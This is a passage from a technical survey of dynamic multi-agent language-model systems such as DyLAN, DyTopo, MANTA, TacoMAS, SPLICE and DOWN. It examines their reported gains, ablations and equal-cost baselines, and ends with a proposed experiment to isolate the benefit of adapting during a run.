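A controller that picks one agent at a time gets one new output before each choice. Other systems let several agents finish a round, after which they may remove an agent, redirect messages or end the discussion. These systems can compare several outputs from the same round, but they must run the whole round before they can react.

These systems also allow more direct tests of whether changing the structure during a task helps, because researchers can often turn off the changes while keeping the agents, their instructions and the starting structure the same.

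### Dropping weak agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced DyLAN in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*. Its agents answer a question at the same time, read one another's answers and answer again. Partway through, a language model ranks the latest answers, and only the agents that gave the best two continue. The run ends when more than two-thirds of the agents agree, or after a maximum number of rounds.

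DyLAN also picks its starting team, based on a trial with a larger group of candidates. In the trial, each agent rates the previous round's answers from 1 to 5, and the program scales each agent's ratings to add up to 1. Let $w_{ij}$ be the scaled rating that agent $j$ gives agent $i$'s previous answer, and let $I_{t,j}$ be agent $j$'s importance in round $t$. Then

$$I_{t-1,i} = \sum_j I_{t,j}\, w_{ij}$$

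The agents that gave the agreed answer in the last round share that round's importance equally. The program works backwards from there and adds up each agent's importance over all rounds.

Suppose agents A, B and C answer in two rounds, and in the second A and B agree while C dissents. Their importance in round two is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A's scaled ratings of the three first-round answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A's first-round importance is therefore $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.45$, B's is 0.35 and C's is 0.20. The totals are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, so C is removed first. C's own ratings have no effect because C ended in the minority, and if C was right, the calculation removes the best agent.

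Selecting agents by score still produced better teams than selecting them at random. On HumanEval, with GPT-3.5 as the backbone, using the score to cut 12 candidates to 8 raised the success rate from 76.2% to 82.9% and reduced calls per problem from 23.0 to 16.9. A random selection scored 75.6%, and a selection GPT-4 made from the agents' descriptions scored 78.0%. But selection by score happens only once per benchmark or subject, before the final run, and the call counts exclude the trial.

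Two other tests concern changes during the run. Liu and colleagues switched off early stopping and the removal of agents separately.

| Version | MATH | Calls | MMLU | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DyLAN | 35.7% | 7.15 | 70.5% | 4.39 |
| No early stopping | 35.0% | 13.00 | 70.1% | 13.00 |
| No removal of agents | 33.8% | 8.20 | 69.9% | 7.05 |

Removing agents raised accuracy by 1.9 points on MATH and 0.6 on MMLU while using fewer calls, so extra computation does not explain the gain. All four agents on MATH had the same instructions, so the ranking model had no specialists to pick out and was filtering out bad answers. Early stopping barely affected accuracy but cut calls by 45% on MATH and 66% on MMLU. These scores are dated, but newer systems also show large savings and small gains in accuracy.

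### Reconnecting agents after every round

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DyTopo*, kept the team and changed who reads whom. In each round of DyTopo:

1. A manager sets a goal for the round.
2. Each agent does its work and writes two short descriptions, one of what it needs and one of what it can offer.
3. A small model turns the descriptions into embeddings, and the program compares every need with every other agent's offer.
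4. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program sends the offering agent's message to the agent that needs it.
5. The manager ends the run or sets the next goal.

In one run, the agents had to write two Python functions about palindromes. In round one, the developer's request for an efficient algorithm matched the researcher's offer of candidate algorithms with a score of 0.52. In round two, the tester's request for the developer's implementation matched the developer's offer of it with a score of 0.77. By round three, few links remained, and the manager asked only for a tidy final answer. Messages arrive after all the agents have finished writing, so an agent can't use what it asked for until the next round.

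The table gives DyTopo's results with gpt-oss-120b. The random version had as many links as DyTopo but rearranged them at random every round. AgentScope is a separate framework with a fixed speaking order and a central hub.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Four agents, no messages | Random links | AgentScope | DyTopo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 95.7 | 93.3 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| APPS (contest programming) | 31.9 | 60.6 | 52.2 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
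| MATH-500 | 60.0 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 14.3 | 25.7 | 34.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 |

DyTopo came first here and with the other three backbone models. Some margins are tiny. Each math set had 70 problems, so DyTopo's lead over random links on MATH-500 was one problem. The scores for the model answering alone also look low, perhaps because each reply was limited to 3,000 to 5,000 tokens. A model that answers once has to fit all its reasoning within that limit, while a team can spread its reasoning over many replies.

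The comparison with random links is the most useful because it keeps the number of links the same and changes only where they go. In Lu and colleagues' HumanEval test with another backbone, MiMo-V2-Flash, random links scored 88.2% over five rounds. DyTopo scored 92.1% whether it could stop early or had to run all five rounds, so matching needs to offers seems to have helped independently of when the run stopped.

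It is less clear whether DyTopo beats a sensible fixed arrangement. The study describes a version with a static graph but gives no scores for it, and AgentScope differs from DyTopo in more than its links, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of changing them. DyTopo's headline scores also depend on the similarity threshold. Its main APPS result with MiMo-V2-Flash, 49.8%, used a threshold of 0.3. At each of the eight other thresholds tested, it scored 47.4% or less, below AgentScope's 48.4%. On Omni-MATH, it beat AgentScope at four thresholds. A fair test would choose the threshold using problems separate from those used for the final scores.

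DyTopo used 9,453 tokens per HumanEval problem, compared with 15,783 for random links and 19,520 for AgentScope. The saving came from stopping early, as it did in DyLAN. DyTopo stopped after 2.6 rounds on average, while the other two always ran for five. Per round, it used about 3,600 tokens, more than the random version's 3,200 or so.

### One repair after an audit

DyTopo redraws its links every round, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the structure only when the record of the run contains signs of trouble.

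In MANTA, a planner reads the task and designs a team of up to five agents. After the team's first turn, an auditor searches the record for faults in the process. For example, two agents may have made the same change to a calendar, or the team may have agreed while its members still listed open problems. If the fault is serious and looks repairable, the planner may revise the team once, with at most three changes, such as adding a critic, rearranging the links from a star to a chain, or giving a struggling agent its own helpers. The program rejects invalid revisions, and the revised team gets one final turn.

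If agents repeat the same calendar change, they should be linked in a chain, so that one makes the change and the others see what it did. A critic is needed when no agent has checked an answer. In one math problem, a single agent gave an answer with low confidence, and the planner added a second agent that only checked that answer. The two then agreed on the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues ran MANTA and 14 other systems three times on 30 questions from each of five benchmarks, with Gemma 4 31B as the backbone. MANTA averaged 74.0%. ADAS, which searches for a good workflow beforehand and then keeps it, came second with 68.2%. Nearly all of MANTA's lead came from the web research benchmark BrowseComp, where it scored 76.7% and ADAS scored 48.9%. Over the other four benchmarks, MANTA averaged 73.3% and ADAS 73.1%.

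Their ablations covered 120 tasks from four of the benchmarks.

| Version | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full MANTA | 71.7% | 100,315 |
| No revision during the run | 60.8% | 72,105 |
| Fixed opening structure, revision allowed | 57.5% | 112,040 |
| No memory of earlier tasks | 66.7% | 78,356 |

Switching off the revision lowered the score by 10.9 points, or 13 tasks. This is one of the largest reported effects of changing a structure during a task. Planning the opening structure for the task had an even larger effect.

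The revision also adds another turn of work, and full MANTA used 39% more tokens than the version without it. The original team might have solved some of the 13 tasks by trying again. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose the missing test, which would replay a run from the audit onward with either the revision or an equal amount of further work by the unchanged team.

They also allowed up to three revisions and found that the team solved more tasks each time the limit rose, but the experiment was biased towards higher limits. They started with no revisions, reran only the failures at each new limit, and counted a task as solved if any attempt had succeeded. Even if revision did nothing, a team that solves a task half the time would be credited with solving it $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$ of the time after four attempts.

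On tasks that rely on searching, MANTA applies a fixed rule instead of asking the planner for a repair. The rule closes down the team and gives all its evidence to the agent that has searched the most. This was the most common operation, accounting for 68 of the 162 across all benchmarks. The auditor recommended a repair in 83 of the 90 BrowseComp runs, so MANTA achieved its lead there with a nearly fixed procedure in which the team searches and then one agent finishes. Designers could write that procedure into a template and skip the audit.

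### Changing links and abilities together

Rearranging a team may not help if its members keep making the same mistakes. *TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the agents' abilities as well as their links. Abilities here are the agents' instructions and memory, and the models' weights stay the same.

TacoMAS starts with a planner, a searcher, a calculator, a verifier and a reflector. After every round, a judge model scores each agent's contribution from 0 to 1, and a coach model writes advice into the agent's memory. Every second round, the coach may also replace up to two agents and add or remove up to four links. The run ends when the answer's score reaches a threshold, when the coach stops it, or after ten rounds. Memories are updated more often than the team and its links so that agents have time to adjust to the current team before it changes.

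One finance question was whether the software company Workday reports gross or net customer retention. The team kept citing secondary sources, so the coach replaced the calculator with a researcher, then replaced the searcher, then brought in an agent that looked for original filings, and finally one that searched only annual and quarterly reports. That agent found the disclosure. The coach chose each replacement in response to what the previous agent had failed to find, and a schedule written before the run could hardly have anticipated those failures.

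The benchmarks are four of those that Kim and colleagues used to compare fixed structures. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Benchmark | Best rival | Rival's score | Puppeteer | TacoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Single agent | 53.9% | 34.0% | 76.7% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | SelfOrg | 68.8% | 60.3% | 74.5% |
| PlanCraft | SwarmAgentic | 81.2% | 55.3% | 88.7% |
| WorkBench | SwarmAgentic | 65.1% | 44.1% | 82.4% |

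SelfOrg redraws the links between its agents every round, while SwarmAgentic designs a team for the task and keeps it throughout the run. Adapting during the run did not guarantee success. Puppeteer adapts this way and still scored far below a single agent on the finance questions.

TacoMAS leads by an average of 13.3 points, but it has an advantage unrelated to its structure. Its coach, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a much stronger model than the agents, and it reviews their work and gives them corrections after every round. The comparison does not include Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone or a fixed team with the same coach. On PlanCraft, at least half the runs finished without any change to the team or its links, so much of the gain there must have come from something else.

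On the finance questions, Xu and colleagues also varied how often the links changed. Accuracy was lower when the links never changed and when they changed too often, which fits their argument for a slow schedule. This is the closest they come to testing structural changes separately from the advice.

They support the design with a proof borrowed from evolutionary game theory. In the model, an agent with contribution $c_v$ has its influence multiplied by $e^{\eta(c_v - \bar{c})}$ each round, where $\bar{c}$ is the team's average and $\eta$ sets how fast influence changes. With $\eta = 1$, two equally influential agents that score 0.8 and 0.4 would have influence in a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 after one round. By the theorem, the team moves towards a stable, high-performing arrangement, apart from some noise. But the proof assumes that each change to the structure is more likely to help than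 to harm, and that is the main thing an experiment would need to test. The program also uses written advice instead of these influence weights.

### Taking back a change

MANTA and TacoMAS keep whatever their revised teams produce. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPLICE, which tries a new link and then decides whether to keep the result.

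In their example of planning a trip abroad, one agent finds a flight with a stop in a third country. Another agent checks the visa rules without seeing the route, because no link carries that information to it. The plan therefore omits a transit visa.

SPLICE first lets the original workflow finish. A small trained model then predicts each answer's quality, and in the main setting the lowest-scoring half get a repair attempt. A second model picks the missing link between two agents that is most likely to change the final answer. The agent at the start of the link writes a message to address the gap, and the program reruns the receiver and every agent that depends on it.

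There are now two answers. A trained selector estimates the probability $p_b$ that the new one is better and the probability $p_h$ that it is worse. It considers how much the receiver's output changed, whether the new material came from the message, and whether the change reached the final answer. If $\hat{r}$ is the predicted score of the original answer, from 0 to 1, SPLICE adopts the new answer only if

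$$p_b(1 - \hat{r}) - p_h\,\hat{r} > 0$$

Suppose $p_b = 0.5$ and $p_h = 0.2$. If the original answer has a predicted score of 0.6, the left-hand side is $0.20 - 0.12 = 0.08$, and the rule selects the new answer. If the predicted score is 0.8, the left-hand side is $0.10 - 0.16 = -0.06$, and the rule keeps the original, because a higher score reduces the possible gain from a change and increases the possible loss.

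Gong and colleagues tested the parts of SPLICE on 230 tool-use requests from ToolBench, using GPT-4o-mini for the agents. The versions below all cost 1.44 times as much as the original workflow.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original workflow | 0.635 |
| Rerun the same agents with no new link or message | 0.667 |
| Receiver revises its own answer | 0.669 |
| New link and message, result always kept | 0.673 |
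| Full SPLICE | 0.686 |

MANTA lacks this control. Rerunning the agents without changing the structure preserved more than 60% of the improvement over the original workflow. The new link and its message added another 1.9 points, and the ability to reject a bad result added 1.3. These effects are modest, but all are significantly above zero in comparisons with equal spending.

Rejecting bad results matters because many changes make answers worse. Across 535 training requests, the link SPLICE chose improved 70 answers and worsened 45. A simpler system that added every missing link and always kept the result raised the average ToolBench score slightly, but it also made some complete answers incomplete, and the share of requests it completed in full fell from 39.6% to 34.3%.

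The selector also worked with newer models without retraining. Across three benchmarks, SPLICE raised the average score of Qwen3.7-Max from 0.836 to 0.867 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.725 to 0.776. SPLICE can restore an old answer, but it cannot reverse an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

### Debating only when the first answer looks doubtful

The length of a run can also depend on the state. Becker's teams stopped when they agreed, and Puppeteer's controller learns when to call its terminator agent. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) places the decision whether to continue earlier, after one agent has answered and before any discussion begins.

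The DOWN system measures the first agent's confidence by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If the average is above a threshold, the first agent's answer is final. Otherwise, two more agents answer, all three revise after reading the others' answers and confidence scores, and a majority vote decides. A question takes one call without a debate and six with one, so if a share $d$ of questions goes to debate, the average is $1 + 5d$ calls per question.

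With Llama-3.1-8B on 229 StrategyQA questions, DOWN averaged 2.53 calls per question, so it debated about 31% of them. It got 71.2% right. Always debating took six calls per question and never debating took one, and both got 70.7% right. DOWN therefore kept the accuracy of a full debate with less than half the calls, but debating barely helped on this test, where DOWN got only one more question right than the single agent.

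With Llama-3.3-70B, DOWN scored 82.5% on the same questions, against 80.4% for the model alone, a gain of five questions. But it averaged only 1.07 calls per question, which means it debated about three questions. Debating three questions can't correct five answers, so part of the gain must come from something else, such as a difference in how the two systems prompted the first agent.

Better evidence for selective debate comes from the answers that changed. When Eo and colleagues raised the threshold so that more questions went to debate, 87% of DOWN's changes with Llama-3.3-70B turned a wrong answer into a right one. In an ordinary debate, 40% did, so debate made more answers wrong than it corrected. The advantage reversed in a team of three different models, where 53% of DOWN's changes were corrections, compared with 69% in the ordinary debate.

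### Stopping when the evidence crosses a line

DOWN decides once whether to make five more calls, while a sequential test decides after every reply whether to make another. The test keeps a running measure of the evidence for each answer and stops when that measure crosses a threshold, so the number of calls depends on how quickly the replies provide enough evidence.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each reply is independently right with probability 0.75. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by $0.75/0.25 = 3$, and each vote for the other answer divides them by 3. If the program is set to stop at 95% certainty, it needs odds of at least 19 to 1. A lead of two votes gives 9 to 1 and a lead of three gives 27 to 1, so the program stops once one answer is three votes ahead.

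The average length of the test depends on how often the replies agree. If each reply favours the same answer with probability 0.95, reaching a lead of three takes about 3.3 calls on average. If each reply is equally likely to favour either answer, it takes nine on average, and some questions take many more. Compared with a fixed team that makes six calls, the test nearly halves the average number of calls in the first case and raises it by half in the second.

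This probably explains why a sequential test on language models cut calls 3.7-fold on GSM8K but raised costs 2.1-fold on MMLU. Capable models tend to reach the same number on GSM8K's school math problems, so the evidence builds up quickly. MMLU's exam questions produce more split votes, so the test keeps making calls without reaching a decision. Capping the number of calls would prevent the worst cases, but the program would then have to give some answers with less certainty than it was set to reach.

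Extra replies may also add less information than the calculation assumes. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so the odds after three matching votes are lower than 27 to 1. The test can then overstate the confidence in a wrong answer and stop too early.

An August 2026 study of four layouts for five-agent teams found that most discussions ended by round two, and that forcing them to continue for six rounds changed accuracy little. If a discussion ends by round two, a system has at most one chance between rounds to drop an agent or change a link. Systems have more room to adapt between rounds on long tasks such as the Workday question, where each round brings in new facts.

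### Finding trouble without the right answer

All these systems must detect problems without access to the correct answer during a run, so they rely on substitutes such as agreement, peer ratings, confidence, or signs of a faulty process. The clearest measure of how well such a substitute works comes from MANTA, where Huang and colleagues compared the audit's first recommendation with the final result in all 450 runs.

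| Benchmark | Wrong runs flagged | Right runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 21 of 21 | 62 of 69 |
| StableToolBench (tool use) | 14 of 16 | 53 of 74 |
| WorkBench | 38 of 51 | 9 of 39 |
| PlanCraft | 1 of 21 | 0 of 69 |
| MATH | 1 of 8 | 1 of 82 |
| All | 75 of 117 | 125 of 333 |

The audit was useful on WorkBench, where mistakes such as repeating an action leave a visible trace. On BrowseComp it flagged nearly every run. On PlanCraft and MATH it missed almost every wrong answer, because agents can follow an orderly procedure and still reason badly. Some of the flagged runs that ended correctly may have been wrong before the repair, so the figures probably understate the audit's accuracy slightly.

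A detector like this can still pay for itself, depending on what the repairs do. Suppose, for illustration, that the table describes the answers before any repair. Let $s$ be the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer and $h$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The flagged runs would gain $75s$ correct answers and lose $125h$, so repairing them helps only if

$$s > \tfrac{125}{75}\,h \approx 1.7\,h$$

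If repairs fix 30% of wrong answers, they must make fewer than 18% of right ones wrong. A system can meet this condition by using a more accurate detector or, like SPLICE, by rejecting repairs that look harmful.

The other substitutes can miss errors in similar ways. DOWN's confidence score measures how predictable the model's wording was to the model itself, so a fluent mistake can score highly. DyLAN stops when three of four agents agree, a rule borrowed from computer networks that must tolerate one faulty machine in four. The rule doesn't help when three agents share a misconception. DyTopo's manager may finish a programming task only if tests pass, but the tester is instructed to describe test cases and expected results, so "passing" may be a language model's judgment rather than the result of running the code.

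A system's design can also draw on correct answers. SPLICE trained its selector on questions with reference answers, which is legitimate but requires known answers to similar questions. DOWN chooses its threshold by comparing accuracy at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which also requires known answers. TacoMAS lists a judge prompt that grades an answer against the question's marking criteria. If the program uses that grade to decide when to stop, it can keep revising until the answer is right, and its scores would overstate how well the same team could do on questions without marking criteria.

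## Whether the gains survive comparison at equal cost

SPLICE kept more than 60% of its improvement when the same agents ran again without a new link. Part of any collaborative system's gain could likewise come from extra computation, and a comparison at equal cost removes that part.

### Why extra calls raise accuracy on their own

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A majority vote over five attempts is then correct with probability

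$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.683$$

The vote raises accuracy by eight points without any communication. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 31.7%.

Self-consistency means sampling several answers and taking the most common one. It is a natural baseline for a multi-agent team because it uses extra calls but no collaboration. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed a 2025 debate study by Choi and colleagues, covering 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a five-agent debate 71.5%, and a vote over the five agents' opening answers, before any agent had read another's, 74.7%. The gain came from having five answers, and the discussion then reduced it by about three points.

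Matching the number of calls isn't enough, because debaters also read one another's answers. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

independent samples, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With five agents, three rounds, a 400-token question and 600-token answers, $r = 0.6$ and $k = 15 + 24 = 39$. The debate makes 15 calls but should face a vote over 39 samples.

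Agents working in parallel may finish sooner than a single agent even if they use more tokens, so a study should state in advance which resources it will match, such as tokens or time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that the match need not be exact. A study can credit a team with a gain only if the baseline used at least as many resources as the team, and it can rule out a gain if a baseline scored as well without using more.

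### Equal effort on prompts

A multi-agent team can also score higher because its developers spent more time on its prompts. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave every method they tuned the same maximum budget for automatic prompt tuning. They tested five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4, on 200 problems from each of three domains: programming contests (Codeforces), chess puzzles (Lichess) and math competitions (AMC).

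Self-Refine allows up to two revisions. In best-of-N, the model writes three independent answers and picks one. In debate, two agents each write an answer, revise it after reading the other's, and pass it to a judge. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, and token use relative to a single chain-of-thought call, with output tokens weighted four times as heavily as input tokens.

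| Method | Codeforces | Lichess | AMC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, task only | 61.6 | 29.5 | 89.3 | 0.8–1.1 |
| One call, chain of thought | 61.5 | 31.0 | 87.9 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 66.1 | 30.7 | 89.8 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Best-of-N | 65.7 | 33.0 | 90.5 | 2.7–3.8 |
| Debate | 63.7 | 31.9 | 89.1 | 3.0–3.4 |

Leins and colleagues found the largest gain over a single call, 4.6 points, with Self-Refine on Codeforces. Self-Refine and best-of-N did significantly better than chain of thought on Codeforces and AMC, but debate did not on any benchmark. The three methods used about two to four times as many tokens as the task-only call. The researchers measured token use but did not equalize it across methods, so even the 4.6-point gain may come from extra computation.

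The gains were no larger on harder problems. On Codeforces, Self-Refine gained 10.4 points in the second-hardest quarter of problems but only 2.0 in the hardest, probably because revision cannot help much if the model never produces a workable solution. A controller that calls a team whenever a question looks hard may therefore waste much of the extra computation. It would need to identify questions that the team can solve and a single agent cannot.

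Results also varied greatly between models. Compared with chain of thought, GLM 4.7 Flash scored 18.0 points higher with best-of-N on Codeforces but 9.5 points lower with debate on AMC. Some of this variation may come from the prompts, because the automatic tuning used only DeepSeek. The tuned chain-of-thought prompt lowered GLM's Codeforces score by 10.5 points, so best-of-N's lead over the plain task prompt was only 7.5 points.

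### Equal thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent systems under the same limit on intermediate reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,000, for example, a single agent could use all 1,000, while four agents with different roles got 250 each. The questions required combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy across two benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

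| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models could barely reason. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average score, though its lead over debate almost disappeared at large budgets. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 5,000 tokens, which scored 47.0% on one benchmark with debate and 41.9% as a single agent.

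The budget was an upper limit, and the systems used different amounts of it. On the same benchmark with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens per question alone, while the sequential team used about 530. The single agent still scored higher, 33.1% to 28.7%. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this is enough to rule out a gain from that team on thinking tokens, even though the two systems used unequal amounts.

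Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ the messages that agents write from it. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message based on a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself. An ideal single agent that reads everything therefore does at least as well as an ideal agent that reads only the messages.

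Real models don't use everything they read, so a team might help by breaking the material into steps. In a test of this idea, the single agent did better when 30% of the context was replaced with random tokens. The sequential team was clearly ahead at 70%, but text is rarely that corrupted in ordinary tasks. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

### A curve instead of a single baseline

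Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared teams with self-consistency at many token budgets by sampling up to 16 answers per question and plotting the accuracy of the vote against the tokens used. A team improves on repeated sampling only if it scores above this curve.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies debated for three rounds, used 19,571 tokens per question and answered 56.7% correctly. This was 1.5 points below the curve, with a 95% interval from 6.5 below to 3.5 above. A mixture of agents, in which a model reads several answers and writes a new one, was 7.2 points below the curve.

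The study also included a placebo debate, in which agents received messages about different questions. They still got 55.0% right, so the content of the real messages seems to have contributed little.

Communication should matter more when agents have different information. In another task, five agents each saw part of the evidence about four candidates, and the part they all saw favoured the wrong one. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, above the curve for independent agents (10.9%) but below random guessing (25%). A single call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. All five agents shared their private evidence in full on only 6% of the problems. A stronger model might do much better.

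Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it had no lead over a baseline that sampled several answers. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so this proportion may not be typical.

### Six workflows under one harness

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares six workflows with a single agent in the same harness, a program that supplies the tasks, tools and scoring. All seven used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. The table gives averages over three runs.

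| System | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat the single agent, and it used 27% more tokens. It solved about 101 more problems per run, 65 of them on a single benchmark of reasoning puzzles. ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and scored lower. The other three also scored lower but used far fewer tokens, so the comparison does not show how they would do with as many tokens as the single agent.

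Discussion sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Across 371 math problems from one ChatEval run, 36 answers changed from right to wrong between the first expert's reply and the final output, and six changed from wrong to right.

The ranking also depended on the task. On GAIA's web and tool questions, Jarvis solved 46.7%, the single agent 37.6%, and EvoAgent 36.4%. With Qwen3-32B as the backbone, the single agent beat all six workflows. These were single runs on 165 questions.

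Fu and colleagues also ran a Claude Code workflow that creates agents as it works. With GPT-4.1, it solved 66.7% of the GAIA questions and used about 53,000 tokens per question, compared with 332,000 for Jarvis. They treat the workflow as a separate case study because it ran in a different program with different limits.

Apart from this case study, these comparisons mostly test fixed structures. They even test AutoGen, which can choose its speakers during a run, in a fixed form. The results are therefore evidence about whether to use several agents, but not about whether a controller should choose among them during a run.

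### One model playing every part

If all the agents share a backbone model, one model can act as each of them by switching instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) makes this argument formally. At each step, a workflow sends the model an agent's instructions and the conversation so far. A single model given the same input produces each reply with the same probability. The next step then starts from the same conversation, so the same is true there, and the workflow and the single model produce the same distribution of runs.

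The argument also covers routing between agents. If the workflow calls a programmer agent after a failed test, the single model can switch to the programmer's instructions at the same point, provided the choice depends only on the visible record and tool results. The proof also assumes that tools give the same result for the same input, and that either the model generates text without randomness or both systems use the same random draws.

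One conversation can also require less computation. A key-value cache stores a model's internal calculations for text it has already read, so the model needs to process only new text. Suppose the task has 1,000 tokens and each of four steps adds another 1,000. Separate agents that read the full record and cannot share a cache process $1{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 3{,}000 + 4{,}000 = 10{,}000$ input tokens, while one conversation processes 4,000.

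The researchers tested the idea with GPT-4o-mini on workflows that AFlow had designed. The table shows scores and the total cost of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Score, separate agents | Score, one model | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
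| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

A single model nearly matched the team on most benchmarks but scored 3.7 points lower on HotpotQA. The experiment differed slightly from the proof because the single model kept the whole conversation. This included material that an individual agent might not have seen, which could distract the model.

The costs for one model are estimates that assume ideal cache reuse. When the researchers ran Qwen3-8B themselves, the AFlow workflow took 53.5 seconds per problem with one model and 55.0 seconds with separate calls. A shorter workflow was slightly slower with one model, so the savings may be smaller in practice.

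The argument fails when agents use different models, because one model cannot reproduce another's abilities. It is also weaker when agents work in parallel. Three agents can run three one-minute searches at the same time and finish in about a minute, while one model that runs them one after another in a single conversation needs about three minutes.

Separate contexts are another exception. A tester that must not see the programmer's reasoning needs a fresh context, and clearing the conversation gives up much of the cache saving. Other agents may hold private data that nobody can combine. But if one agent could read everything, dividing the information usually lowers performance. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of a model, each with half the information, with a single copy that had all of it. Across 32 kinds of task, the weakest models of the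 11 tested succeeded roughly half as often in pairs as alone, and stronger models lost less. Pairs that failed often invented facts, did not ask each other questions or accepted an answer without checking it.

The simulation argument shows only that the agents may not need separate conversations, so dividing a task into steps could still be useful. It also leaves open whether the next instruction should follow a fixed schedule or depend on the state, since one model can do either.

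### A test that would isolate runtime adaptation

To measure the value of runtime adaptation, a study would keep the agents, models, tools and budget the same, along with the rules for what each agent can read. The only difference would be whether the next choice depends on the state. A controller that reads the state would compete with four alternatives:

- the best fixed order, found with as much search as the controller had training
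- per-task selection
- a random order
- the same controller, shown the wrong state

A trained controller has learned from hundreds of runs, while researchers often pick a fixed order by hand. Both should get the same search effort, so if training used 800 runs, the search for a fixed order should also get 800. The test budget should include the controller's own tokens. The fixed order should also be able to stop early if the controller can, since otherwise the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing agents from the benefit of stopping early.

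For the wrong-state arm, the program could give the controller a record from another run of the same task at the same turn, while the agents still see the correct record. The controller would have the right task and turn number but no information about what had just happened. If its results stayed the same, it could not be making useful choices based on the current run. The placebo debate was similar, but it gave the wrong messages to the agents.

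Let $V$ be the average result of each system. The controller's lead over a random order separates into three parts:

$$V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{random}} = (V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{task}}) + (V_{\text{task}} - V_{\text{fixed}}) + (V_{\text{fixed}} - V_{\text{random}})$$

Suppose the random order solves 58% of tasks, the best fixed order 70%, per-task selection 74% and the runtime controller 75%. Of the controller's 17-point gain over the random order, 12 points come from finding a good fixed order, four from matching the order to the task, and only one from adapting during the run.

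Small differences between systems take many tasks to detect. If two systems' success rates differ by two percentage points and their outcomes differ on 10% of tasks, a study needs about 2,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many of the published comparisons use fewer than 300.

### How close existing studies come

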